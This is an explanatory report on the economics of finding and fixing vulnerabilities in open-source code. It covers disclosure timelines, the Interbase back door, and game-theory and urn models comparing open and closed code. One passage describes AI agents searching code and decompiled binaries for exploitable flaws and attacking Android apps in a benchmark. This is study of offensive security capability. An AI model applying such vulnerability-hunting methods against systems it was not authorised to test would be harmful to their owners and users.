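# Many eyes and free riders: how defenders and attackers find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software

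## How a vulnerability in shared code is found, exploited and fixed

Source code is the text that programmers write. Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software. The company that makes a closed-source program keeps the source code private and gives users only a compiled version, which consists of instructions for a machine. Both kinds of software contain mistakes, and a mistake that an attacker can use to break a program's security is called a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability.

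Defenders, or honest testers, search open code for vulnerabilities so that somebody will fix them, while attackers search for vulnerabilities to exploit or sell. Both can read the same code. Whether that helps defenders more than attackers depends a good deal on how people find vulnerabilities in shared code and how long a fix takes to reach everyone who uses it.

### One library, thousands of products

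Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. For a common job, such as reading a picture file or encrypting a connection, they use a library, which is ready-made code that other programs can call. An open-source library costs nothing to use, and its more obvious faults have usually been fixed over years of use, so thousands of products contain the same one. Libraries also use other libraries, so a company can ship code that nobody there chose. A grave vulnerability that came to light in 2021 in Log4j, a Java library for writing log entries, affected about 17,000 Java packages, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026). Larger pieces of shared code are also widely reused. Linux runs in air-conditioners, televisions and cars as well as on servers, as Anderson (2020) points out in *Economics*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering.

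Each project has one or more maintainers, who decide what goes into the code and fix problems in it. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than 30 million lines of code and thousands of developers. A proposed change to the kernel must pass review by the maintainer for that part of the system, then public review on a mailing list and testing in a trial version, before it is released. Many libraries have no such process, and one person may do all the work in their spare time.

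### The timeline

Picload, an imaginary but popular open-source library, turns picture files into pixels on a screen. A picture file can begin with a table of its colours and the table's length. Picload sets aside memory for 256 colours, then copies in the number of colours stated in the file. Ordinary files never have more than 256, but an attacker can make one with 5,000, and the extra data then spills into neighbouring memory. By choosing this extra data carefully, the attacker can make the computer run instructions hidden in the picture. A single line of code fixes the flaw by rejecting any file with more than 256 colours.

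| Day | Step | What happens | Who can know of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduced | A programmer adds the code for colour tables and forgets the check | Anyone who looks closely enough |
| 1,000 | Found | A defender notices that the check is missing | The defender |
| 1,002 | Reported | The defender writes privately to the maintainer | The defender and the maintainer |
| 1,030 | Fixed | The maintainer adds the check to the public source code | Anyone who reads the change |
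| 1,040 | Released | The maintainer publishes a new version, with a notice about the vulnerability | Everyone |
| 1,100 | Installed | A photo-printing shop updates its website | Everyone, but the shop is now safe |

The response time, written L, runs from the defender's discovery until the fix is running on a user's machine. L is 100 days for the print shop, but it varies among Picload's users. A phone that updates itself overnight might be safe on day 1,041, and a forgotten server might never get the fix. The patch gap is the part of the response time between the fix becoming public and the user installing it. For the print shop, this is the 70 days from day 1,030 to day 1,100.

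Public records of real cases are rarely this complete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected public data on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. The data included a fix date for 15.7% of them and a date for the report to the vendor for none. The order of the steps also varies. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) reports 106 Java package vulnerabilities that were formally announced before the fixed version was released, which left projects that relied on those packages without a fix to install for weeks to months.

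### Two races and the exposure window

Defenders and attackers can start searching for a vulnerability on day 0. The defenders' discovery rate, D, is the chance per day that they collectively find a given vulnerability, and the attackers' discovery rate, A, is the same chance for attackers. If D is one in a thousand, defenders take 1,000 days on average to find the vulnerability, which is roughly how long it took with Picload. If attackers find it first, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know about and the maintainers do not.

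A defender who finds the mistake first has not yet protected anybody. Attackers may find it independently on day 1,020, while the maintainer is still testing the repair. To keep the print shop safe throughout, the defender has to find the mistake ahead of the attackers by at least L.

The fix is published on day 1,030, and the change to the public code shows exactly which line was wrong. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, call a published patch "a roadmap to the bug". Even attackers who found nothing in the first thousand days can now work out what the new line prevents and build an exploit for the old version. Users have to install the new version before that happens. The defenders' skill at searching no longer matters, and the print shop's safety depends on how quickly its administrator installs the update.

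The exposure window is the time during which attackers know of a vulnerability and users are not yet protected. For the print shop its length depends on when, if ever, the attackers learned of the mistake:

- If they found it themselves on day 900, the window is 200 days, and for the first 102 of these the maintainer knows nothing.
- If they learned of it from the fix and understood it on day 1,033, the window is 67 days.
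- If no attacker ever took an interest in Picload, there is no window at all, although L is still 100 days.

### Ways of searching

The oldest way to find a vulnerability is to read the code. This needs no equipment and can uncover almost any kind of mistake, but it is slow, and few people are good at it. Code can also be open without anyone having inspected it, as a post on a security blog run by Microsoft, which sells closed-source software, fairly pointed out. Static analysis programs do some of this work by scanning source code for suspicious patterns without running it, but they raise many false alarms.

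Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input and watching for crashes. A fuzzer aimed at Picload would randomly alter picture files millions of times, and eventually one would have too many colours. The method is cheap and runs day and night, but it is bad at finding mistakes that show only under a rare coincidence. Bajaj and colleagues describe a Linux vulnerability that survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing because triggering it required two separate operations to overlap within a tiny interval.

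A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a vulnerability. Bounties draw in outsiders who search with existing techniques, and give them a legal way to sell what they find. Apple offers up to $2 million for the most serious vulnerabilities.

AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and act on the results, are the newest searchers. Carlini and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what could go wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it gave up or had a report with a working demonstration. To avoid hundreds of copies of the same finding, the researchers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold something interesting, then started each agent on a different file. A last agent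 checked whether each report was real and worth a maintainer's time. In Picload, the search would begin with the code that reads picture files, because it handles data from strangers.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a survey of the published evidence, that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help. A year later, vulnerability reports from systems built on open-weight models proved valid about as often as an expert's. Anyone, including attackers, can download and run these models.

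A searcher who has only the compiled program can still fuzz it, because fuzzing needs no source code. Reading the program is harder, because compiling removes the programmer's comments and most of the names. The searcher must rebuild an approximate source text with a decompiler, a job that specialists used to do. Carlini and colleagues had their model rebuild the source and then search it, testing each guess against the original program, and found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. Attackers can also compare a compiled program before and after an update to locate the repair, so with closed software, too, they race to exploit a flaw before users install the fix.

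*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to source code helps AI agents attack apps. Five agents attacked 13 Android apps, sometimes with only the compiled app, its code deliberately scrambled, and sometimes with the source code as well. Without the source code, they broke at least one of an app's security rules in 28.8% of the combinations of agent, app and type of attack, compared with 32.8% when they had it. The number of distinct vulnerabilities rose more sharply, from 12 to 17. All 13 apps are open source, though, so the models may have been trained on their code, and a program whose source code has never been public could well be harder to attack.

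### Reporting in private

On day 1,000, Picload's defender had to choose between publishing the vulnerability at once and reporting it privately to the maintainer. Publishing would warn users and put pressure on the maintainer, but it would also inform every attacker. The maintainer might ignore a private report or, as Anderson notes, respond with a lawyer's letter. The Victorians had a similar argument over whether it was responsible to print books about lockpicking, and eventually decided that it was.

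Most of the software world has settled on coordinated disclosure, a compromise in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. The private period is called the embargo. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing go-between in such cases, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation (including prioritisation), remediation, public awareness and deployment. Most of the validation and remediation falls to the maintainer, who has to confirm that the report is true, weigh it against others in the queue, and write a fix that breaks nothing else. Validation has become a burden in itself because AI agents now report vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can review them, as Zhang and colleagues observe.

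Deadlines exist because maintainers may otherwise never act. According to *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020), npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, gave maintainers 45 days, after which it could publish a vulnerability even without a fix. Giving maintainers more time can also add risk. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies, warns that attackers may find the vulnerability on their own during a long embargo, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

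Vulnerabilities in open-source software are harder to keep secret for two reasons. First, the fix usually goes into public code, so an attentive attacker could have found the Picload flaw on day 1,030, ten days before the announcement, despite the embargo. A maintainer can describe the change vaguely to avoid drawing attention to it, but users are then slower to install it, and CISA advises against such silent fixes. Second, many companies may use the same code in their products. A phone maker that builds Picload into its own software must prepare its own update, and would like advance notice to do so. For software as widespread as Linux, Anderson writes, there may be too many such firms for the core developers to trust them all.

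### Who pays for the looking

Economists would call a well-tested Picload a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and there is no practical way to stop anyone from using it. Clean air and national defence are the usual examples. Markets left to themselves supply too little of a public good, because whoever pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. People who benefit from a public good without helping to provide it are called free riders. The print shop is a free rider because it benefits from every repair to Picload but has never read a line of its code, and the same is true of nearly everyone else who uses the library.

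An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two companies use Picload, a thorough check of the code costs $60,000, and a checked library is worth $40,000 to each. The check would be worth $80,000 to them together, but a company paying for it alone would lose $20,000. Unless the two can agree to split the bill, neither pays, and that is an equilibrium. If the checked library were worth $70,000 to each, there would be a different equilibrium, in which one company pays for the check and the other rides free.

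There are four main views of who gains from open code. The first is that more eyes make open code safer, because each added defender shortens the time a vulnerability goes unnoticed. The second is that extra defenders hardly help past a certain point, since attackers can still find the vulnerability, or learn of it from the fix, before users install the fix. The third is that openness speeds up attackers and defenders equally, and that bug hunting may not be worthwhile if so many vulnerabilities remain that removing one barely slows attackers down. The fourth is that most users leave the checking to others, so few people examine even a popular library. These views differ on how many people and machines search on each side, whether repairs use up the supply of vulnerabilities (depletion), whether both sides find the same ones (rediscovery), how long users wait for protection, and whether money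 for testing and repair changes the outcome.

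## The view that more eyes make open code safer

The belief that openness helps defenders began with ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a survey of military cryptography. One of its rules was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas gives the modern version in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*: the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else should be considered public knowledge. An army that loses a cipher machine can then keep using the same system with new keys.

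Anyone can follow this rule without publishing anything. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2002) that publication would have brought little benefit in Kerckhoffs's day, because there was no large community of cryptographers to criticise a published design. Publishing became useful once such a community existed. Every cryptographic system Schneier could think of that was developed in secret and later disclosed had flaws that the community found.

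Schneier (1999) gave examples in an earlier *Crypto-Gram*. American mobile phone companies used their own secret ciphers, which cryptographers broke once the designs leaked. Microsoft also designed PPTP, a protocol for private network connections, in secret. Schneier's company described its flaws in 1998, Microsoft repaired it, and a second review a year later revealed more. Meanwhile, the US government was choosing a new standard cipher from five public candidates. Schneier expected the world's best cryptographers to spend thousands of hours evaluating them, which no company could afford to pay for.

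Schneier extended the argument to all security software. He thought open code was no better than closed code when first written, but should have far fewer flaws after two years because outsiders would have found many and maintainers would have fixed them. He gave no counts to support this. Ciphers also attract scrutiny more easily than ordinary software. A cipher is short, and whoever breaks an important one can publish a paper about it, whereas a library like Picload is one of many thousands and reviewing it brings no such recognition. Schneier recognized this problem, saying he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that no one had ever evaluated. In 2002 he made his conditions explicit, saying that publication helps when many people are able and willing to examine a design and others on the same side can learn from its mistakes. He would have kept missile guidance secret because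 it doesn't meet the second condition.

### What Raymond's rule covers

In the early 1990s Linus Torvalds sometimes released new, buggy versions of the Linux kernel more than once a day and treated its users as fellow developers. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that this worked because, with "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", people will quickly pin down almost every problem, and somebody will find the fix obvious. He made this the eighth in a list of rules, shortened it to "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named it Linus's Law.

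A beta-tester uses an unfinished program and reports what goes wrong. Each extra tester tests the program in a slightly different way and brings different tools to the problem, so even the deepest bug is more likely to be simple for somebody. Testers report to a coordinating developer and hardly need to talk to one another, so a thousand can work at once. Frequent releases spread fixes quickly, which keeps people from chasing bugs that someone else has already fixed. Raymond accepted a correction from Torvalds, who said that one person usually finds the problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

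All of this concerns faults that people run into while using a program. Millions of people could open pictures with Picload for years and notice nothing, because the colour table in an ordinary file never has more than 256 entries. Schneier, writing at about the same time as Raymond, argued that "no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw", because an insecure program can work perfectly. He was right about ordinary use, but the claim is too strong, because fuzzing is a kind of testing and finds many vulnerabilities. Raymond pointed out that Linux ran for months without crashing, but that is little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker.

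Rule 8 doesn't mention reading code either, and it isn't limited to open source. Microsoft used both points against the popular version of the argument. More than a million people tried out a major update to Windows XP before its release, and none of them needed the source code. Its blog post also compared two imaginary projects with 500 active users each, an open one with five core developers and about 20 users who help with the code, and a closed one with 50 developers and 50 testers. Microsoft saw no reason to expect the open project to find and fix more bugs. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but supporters of open source concede much the same. One of them, in *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code*, prefers open code for all security software but still calls the many-eyes belief a dangerous myth, because too few of the people looking are experts. A better rule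 for vulnerabilities is that the more people who know what to look for and do look, the sooner one of them will find a given mistake. Openness can help to recruit those people, though most users may leave the job to others.

### The Interbase back door

Another argument against secrecy doesn't depend on anyone volunteering. Schneier (2004) argued in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrets are fragile because, once lost, they can't be recovered. In May 2004 somebody stole and published source code for the software that ran Cisco's internet routers. Citing Kerckhoffs, Raymond warned in *If only Cisco code had been open source* that if the routers were secure only while their code was private, everyone would soon find out the hard way.

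The case that advocates of openness know best is a back door that a lucky reader found in the source code of Interbase, a database program sold by the American software company Borland. In 1994 Borland added user accounts to Interbase and stored the names and passwords in a separate database. The program then had to open that database to check a password, but it couldn't open any database without a password. Borland's engineers got round this by writing a permanent account into the program, with the user name "politically" and the password "correct". According to CERT/CC's *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001), anyone who could reach an Interbase server over the network could use this account to change anything in its databases, and customers could neither delete the account nor change its password by normal means.

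Borland published the source code in July 2000. Starkey (2001), who wrote the emergency repair, reports in *The Borland Back Door* that a developer on Firebird, an open-source version of the same program, "stumbled into the code" in the week before Christmas. The back door had lasted about six years in closed code before the developer found it, about five months after the code was published.

This case is limited evidence that open code is safer. The two words were also in the compiled program, and Starkey noted that anybody who printed out its text would have seen them. Interbase had been protected because nobody thought to look. Opening the source made the discovery easier for attackers as well as for the Firebird developer, and attackers had the same five months to make it. CERT/CC had received no reports of abuse by January 2001, but nobody could say what had happened since 1994, and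 the engineers who installed the account had known about it throughout. Schneier (2001), in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons*, concluded that open source "sometimes" helps security, and added that things would have gone very differently if the finder had wanted to break into systems.

Openness helped less once the back door had been found. Starkey reckoned that any programmer who heard that a back door existed could find it in the source in about five minutes, so the Firebird group told almost nobody. They asked SourceForge, which hosted the code, to take it offline, but SourceForge refused. Starkey wrote a program that overwrote the account and password in installed copies with random bytes, and kept its source code private to slow attackers. The announcement came on 10 January 2001, about three weeks after the discovery. Within days there were reports of people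 scanning the internet for servers that still had the back door.

### A game between good and bad hats

One case can't show what would have happened if Interbase had stayed closed. According to In-Uck Park and Sunoo Park, the security profession's dislike of secrecy rests mostly on collective experience of this kind. Their October 2026 paper, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, presents what they describe as the first rigorous model of the question. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

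The players are hackers, whom Park and Park call hats, after the slang terms "white hat" and "black hat". Good hats report the vulnerabilities they find, and bad hats exploit or sell them. Each hat has a level of skill and a motivation, written z, which measures how much a find is worth to that person. Skill follows the same distribution in both groups, but bad hats tend to be more motivated, because a vulnerability can sell for a large sum on the black market, while a good hat can expect some professional credit and perhaps a bounty. For any given value of z, a larger share of bad hats than of good hats has a motivation above it.

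Each hat chooses a system to search, or stays at home. Searching an open system costs nothing. Searching a closed one costs k, which covers the extra work and also the risk that the owner will sue. The first hat to find a vulnerability wins the system. If several hats search the same one, each wins with a probability proportional to a weight w that rises with skill s:

p(i) = w(s(i)) / [w(s(1)) + w(s(2)) + … + w(s(n))]

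A hat with weight 3 beats a hat with weight 1 three times in four, and a hat who searches alone always wins. So in the game, unlike in Raymond's account, a single searcher is enough to find the mistake, and extra searchers change who finds it but don't speed up the search.

Two forces, congestion and selection, determine that. Congestion means that everybody's chances fall as more hats crowd into one system, which pushes some of them from the free, open system towards the closed one. Selection occurs because the closed system's entry cost is worth paying only for hats who stand to gain a lot from winning, and those hats are disproportionately bad.

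Park and Park begin with two hats and two systems that are identical except that one is open and the other closed. Winning is worth V_B to a bad hat and a smaller amount, V_G, to a good one, and searching the closed system has a cost of k. In Lemma 1, they show that if V_B is at least 2k and both systems have a winner, the winner of the closed system is more likely to be a bad hat than the winner of the open one. The condition on V_B ensures that the closed system is sometimes worth searching. If both hats always searched the open system, the least skilled would win less than half the time, so a bad hat with the least skill would expect less than V_B/2. By switching to the closed system, that hat would win for certain and keep V_B − k, which is at least V_B/2 when V_B is at least 2k. If k were higher, neither hat might search the closed system.

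Theorem 1 replaces the two hats with a large, uncertain number, whose average is λ, and lets the two systems differ in value. It has three parts, and each holds in every equilibrium:

- (a) If a system has a winner, that winner is more likely to be a good hat when the system is open than when it is closed. This needs no further condition.
- (b) The overall chance that a good hat wins, counting the cases in which nobody comes, is higher for the open system, provided λ is large enough.
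- (c) The overall chance that a bad hat wins is higher for the closed system, provided λ is large enough and good hats are rarer at the top of the motivation scale. Precisely, above some level of z the density of good hats, divided by that of bad hats, must stay below a fixed number smaller than one.

The proof uses a cutoff in z. At a given skill, hats above the cutoff pay k and search the closed system, and the rest search the open one. A good hat and a bad hat with equal skill and motivation choose alike, but more of the bad hats lie above the cutoff, so the closed system gets more than its share of them, which proves part (a). As λ grows, the chance of winning either system shrinks, so k is worth paying only for a larger and larger prize. The cutoff therefore rises without limit, which is why part (c) needs its condition about the top of the scale. The number of hats in each system still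 grows, so both almost certainly have a winner, and the comparison in part (a) becomes a comparison of overall risk. Park and Park prove a similar result for many systems with different values and entry costs.

### Two hats, then ten

An example with two equally skilled hats, each bad with probability 1/2, shows why the theorem requires many hats. A win is worth 10 to a bad hat and 2 to a good one, and k is 3. Good hats would lose money on the closed system even if they won, so they always choose the open one.

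A bad hat chooses the closed system with probability q. The rival is there with probability q/2, and then each wins half the time, so the closed system is worth 10(1 − q/4) − 3, or 7 − 2.5q. By the same reasoning, the open system is worth 5 + 2.5q. If one were worth more, bad hats would move to it, so in equilibrium the two are worth the same, and q is 0.4.

| | Closed system | Open system |
|---|---|---|
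| Chance that at least one hat searches it | 36% | 96% |
| Chance that the winner is bad, if there is a winner | 100% | 37.5% |
| Overall chance that a bad hat wins | 36% | 36% |
| Overall chance that a good hat wins | 0% | 60% |

Only attackers break the closed system, as expected from the lemma. An attacker is still equally likely to break either system, because 64% of the time no one tries to break the closed one. The exact tie is specific to k = 3. At k = 2, an attacker breaks the closed system 51% of the time and the open one 26%, but at k = 4 the figures are 19% and 44%, so the closed system is safer.

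Keeping the code closed stops working as a defence when there are more hats. With ten hats and k still at 4, a bad hat wins the closed system about 82% of the time and the open one about 41%. This is because at least one bad hat nearly always finds the closed system worth visiting, while good hats never do.

### How many searchers the result needs

Park and Park estimate how large λ has to be for parts (b) and (c) to hold. They assume that a fifth of all hats are bad and that the two systems are equally valuable, and they vary the entry cost, the spread of skill and the gap in motivation. Rewards are scaled so that a win is worth 2 to a bad hat on average. The table gives some of their results.

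| Average motivation of good hats, relative to bad hats | k = 0.5, best hat has 1.2 times the weight of the worst | k = 1, twice the weight | k = 2, five times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 75% | 8 | 16 | 63 |
| 88% | 11 | 26 | 250 |
| 95% | 15 | 54 | 4,303 |

These are upper bounds, and the true thresholds are probably a good deal lower. A famous program could easily have 60 potential searchers. A small library might not, and it would then be closer to the two-hat example, where secrecy can be safer. The number of searchers needed also becomes large if good hats are nearly as keen as bad ones, perhaps because bounties are generous, since selection then has little effect.

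### What the game leaves out

The result depends on the assumption that searching an open system takes no effort, but reading code carefully takes time. If searching takes even a little effort, each hat's chance of winning falls as the number of hats grows, until only the highly motivated search and the number of searchers stops growing. The ratio of good to bad hats among the searchers then drifts towards the same value in every system, and the advantage of openness can disappear in the limit. Park and Park acknowledge that their theorem does not carry over directly to this case. They reply that it still holds if searching takes no effort for some good hats, however few, such as those who find a vulnerability by accident, as the Firebird developer did. They also expect a small amount of effort to change little at realistic numbers of hats, which is plausible, but they argue from approximations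 and do not prove it.

All the searchers in the game are outsiders, and everyone who looks at a closed system incurs k. A software company's own testers don't, because they have the source code. The model therefore doesn't cover Microsoft's argument for qualified staff who are paid to look. A company with a strong internal team could offset some of the selection effect, but a company without one can't use this defense.

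"More secure" is also relative here. In one variant, Park and Park let each hat search as many systems as they like. All of them then search every open system, and the probability that a bad hat gets to a given system first equals the share of bad hats in the population. If a fifth of hats were bad, attackers would be first to one open system in five. Closed systems do even worse once there are enough hats.

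The largest omission is what happens after the discovery. The game ends when somebody wins, and it counts a win for a good hat as safety, as if the response time L were zero. Park and Park discuss how AI tools might affect their result. The tools let more people search, and maintainers already can't keep up with the reports, so good hats may get less satisfaction from reporting while exploits become easier for bad hats to produce. Either change would widen the gap in motivation and strengthen the theorem. But the backlog of reports also delays fixes, which leaves users exposed after a good hat has won, as Interbase's customers were for at least three weeks. That delay is the starting point for the view that attackers set the limit.

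## The view that attackers set the limit

More defenders can find a vulnerability sooner, but they can't slow attackers down while users wait for the fix. On this view, the attackers' strength limits how safe shared code can become.

In *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (2010), Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch expressed this view mathematically. They modelled only the search for vulnerabilities, not the writing or installing of fixes, and compared two imaginary copies of one program, one open and one closed. They were surprised to find that adding defenders could not raise the defenders' chance of winning above a certain limit.

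They started from the premise, accepted by both sides, that mistakes are easier to find in open code. This helps each attacker directly. Each extra defender helps less than the last, because defenders often find the same mistakes. If each defender has a 10% chance of finding a mistake, ten together have a 65% chance and twenty have an 88% chance.

### A daily draw from two urns

In Härtig and colleagues' first version, everyone looked at the code once. The attackers won if any of them found a vulnerability, and the defenders won only if together they found every vulnerability. The researchers dropped this version because both sides could fail at once and because real searchers keep looking. The defenders need to find each vulnerability before the attackers do.

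The improved model therefore follows one vulnerability, such as the missing check in Picload. Each ball in an urn stands for a place where a mistake might be, either a piece of code or an input to try. One black ball represents the missing check. Every day, each attacker and each defender draws a ball and puts it back. The first side to draw the black ball wins, and if both sides draw it on the same day, the attackers win.

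Attackers and defenders draw from separate urns. An attacker draws the black ball with probability p and a defender with probability q. When the code is open, p equals q. When it is closed, only the company's staff count as defenders, and p is smaller because attackers have to work from the compiled program. Everyone puts the ball back, so the chances of finding the mistake stay the same every day, however much people have already searched.

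With a attackers and d defenders, the chance that at least one person on a side draws the black ball on a given day is:

- attackers: p̂ = 1 − (1 − p)^a
- defenders: q̂ = 1 − (1 − q)^d

On any day, the defenders win with probability q̂(1 − p̂), because they have to draw the black ball while every attacker misses it. The attackers win with probability p̂, whatever the defenders do. Otherwise the race starts afresh the next morning. The defenders' overall chance is their share of the days that decide the race:

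q̂(1 − p̂) / (q̂(1 − p̂) + p̂)

If each side has a 50% chance of finding the vulnerability each day, the defenders win only a third of the time, because ties go to the attackers. Recruiting enough people to raise q̂ to 1 gives the defenders their highest possible chance of winning, 1 − p̂. When p̂ is small, a q̂ of one half already gets them close to that maximum.

For a program with e vulnerabilities, Härtig and colleagues raise the defenders' chance of winning a single race to the power e, since one defeat is enough to compromise the program. Even when the ceiling on that chance is high, the chance of winning every race can be much lower. A 97.5% chance of winning each race becomes a 69% chance of winning all fifteen.

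### Fifteen vulnerabilities and 500 attackers

Their example is a program with a million lines of code, roughly the size of Firefox at the time. They estimated from published error counts that it would contain 15 vulnerabilities. They found no good studies of how many attackers such a program draws, so they assumed 500. A defender's daily chance of finding a given vulnerability ranges from 0.001% to 0.005%. They measure the benefit of having the source code as the ratio of q to p, which they vary from 10 down to 1, where 1 means open source.

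The table shows how many defenders it takes to have a 60% or a 90% chance of finding all 15 vulnerabilities before the attackers.

| Source code | 60%, q = 0.001% | 60%, q = 0.005% | 90%, q = 0.001% | 90%, q = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, attackers 10 times slower | 1,455 | 1,500 | 7,360 | 8,774 |
| Hidden, 5 times slower | 2,931 | 3,126 | 15,309 | 24,835 |
| Hidden, 2 times slower | 7,501 | 9,023 | 43,869 | impossible |
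| Open | 15,630 | 26,245 | 124,176 | impossible |

With open code, defenders also cannot reach a 90% chance of winning every race at the middle value of q, 0.002%. In the bottom right-hand case, their chance cannot exceed 69%, so the attackers win at least one race nearly a third of the time, however many people volunteer. With 20,000 defenders, the defenders' chance is 55%, and another 20,000 raise it only to 65%.

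These figures look worse for open source than they should, because the 90% target is too strict. Härtig and colleagues based it on a finding that an exploit existed before disclosure for 15% of vulnerabilities. That is a rate per vulnerability, but they applied their target to all 15 vulnerabilities at once. By their formula, a 90% chance of winning each race takes only about 4,600 to 5,200 defenders with open code, and none of the cases is impossible.

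The table is also better at showing how many extra defenders an open project needs than at showing whether a project should be open. If source code makes each attacker ten times as fast, an open project needs somewhat more than ten times as many defenders to do as well as a closed one. Whether it can find enough depends on how much source code speeds up attackers, and the speedup was much smaller than tenfold for the AI agents in the MobileCybench test.

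Härtig and colleagues concluded that "obscurity is an effective deterrent" and that a larger crowd of defenders generally doesn't make up for losing it. They added that nobody should rely on obscurity or openness alone, and they argued for open source on grounds their model doesn't cover. A closed-source company that learns of a vulnerability can keep quiet and save the fix for a later bundle, while publication pushes it to act. Open projects don't have to release half-tested software to meet a commercial deadline. Governments that distrust a foreign supplier can inspect open code for themselves, and students and researchers can learn from it.

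### Where the ceiling comes from

Härtig and colleagues took the ceiling as proof that perfect security is out of reach. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the ceiling has a simpler source.

With unlimited numbers, the defenders draw the black ball on the first day. They then lose only if an attacker also draws it that day, because ties go to the attackers. The ceiling of 1 − p̂ is the chance that no attacker does. If ties went to the defenders, there would be no ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the length of a round. If everybody searched at the same speed but rounds lasted an hour instead of a day, it would rise from 69% to 98%, and with week-long rounds it would fall to 7%.

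Härtig and colleagues counted ties as wins for the attackers because an attacker can release a crude exploit at once, while defenders have to test a fix, distribute it and wait for users to install it. A round therefore acts as a delay, and the model includes a little of the response time that Härtig and colleagues had meant to leave out.

The disguise comes off if discoveries can happen at any moment. Let A and D again be the attackers' and defenders' discovery rates. With no delay, the defenders come first with probability

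D / (A + D)

which approaches 1 as D grows, so there is no ceiling. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, use the same formula for the chance that a defender is the first to discover a vulnerability.

Now add a response time of L days. The defenders have to come first, and then the attackers have to find nothing for L more days, which has probability e^(−AL). The chance that users are safe throughout is

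e^(−AL) × D / (A + D)

and its ceiling is e^(−AL), the chance that attackers find nothing during the delay. With 500 attackers at 0.005% each, A is 0.025 a day. A delay of one day gives a ceiling of 97.5% for one vulnerability and 69% for fifteen, exactly as in the urn model. With a delay of 30 days, the ceiling is 47% for one vulnerability, and the chance of protecting all fifteen in time is about one in 77,000.

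Attackers and response time together set the limit, and defenders have some control over response time. The limit also depends heavily on A. At 0.025 a day, attackers find any given vulnerability after 40 days on average, which is quick compared with the six years that the Interbase back door lasted. If A were 0.001 a day, a 30-day delay would leave the limit at 97%.

### Days of exposure

Counting who finds a vulnerability first treats an attacker who is an hour ahead the same as one who is a year ahead. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) instead assumes that a vulnerability does no harm if both sides find it within some period, whichever side finds it first. If a program has ten vulnerabilities and each side finds a random selection, attackers end up with an average of 0.9 zero-days when both sides find one, 2.5 when both find five, and none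 when both find all ten. More searching by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, and there is no ceiling. But attackers can do harm before a fix arrives, even when both sides find the vulnerability within the same period.

The mean length of the exposure window falls between these two measures, because it counts the days. Defenders take 1/D days on average to find the vulnerability, and the fix takes another L. The safe part of that time lasts until the attackers find it, or until the fix arrives if that happens sooner. On average it is 1/A times the chance that the attackers find the vulnerability before the fix arrives. Subtracting the safe part from the total gives the mean exposure window per vulnerability:

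- with no delay: A / (D(A + D))
- with a delay of L: 1/D + L − 1/A + e^(−AL) × D / (A(A + D))

The table, also calculated for this report, keeps A at 0.025 a day and shows the percentage chance that users are safe throughout if defenders are as skilled as the 500 attackers.

| Defenders | No delay | L = 7 days | L = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 days (50%) | 23.8 days (42%) | 39.4 days (24%) |
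| 1,000 | 6.7 days (67%) | 9.4 days (56%) | 22.6 days (31%) |
| 5,000 | 0.4 days (91%) | 1.5 days (76%) | 11.2 days (43%) |
| Unlimited | 0 days (100%) | 0.6 days (84%) | 8.9 days (47%) |

A project with 5,000 defenders and a 30-day response time gains only 2.3 days from an unlimited supply of further defenders, but 9.7 days from cutting its response time to a week. A project with 500 defenders gains slightly more from doubling their number (16.9 days) than from the same cut in response time (15.7 days). So the eyes-first view is reasonable while defenders are scarce and becomes less so as their number grows.

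In the formula, attackers can strike as soon as they find a vulnerability. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, allows for the time they need to build a working exploit. In that model, repair time and exploit time are both measured from when somebody discovers the vulnerability. The exposure window is the repair time minus the exploit time, or zero if the exploit takes longer. If repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI makes exploit writing four times as fast, they are exposed for 25.

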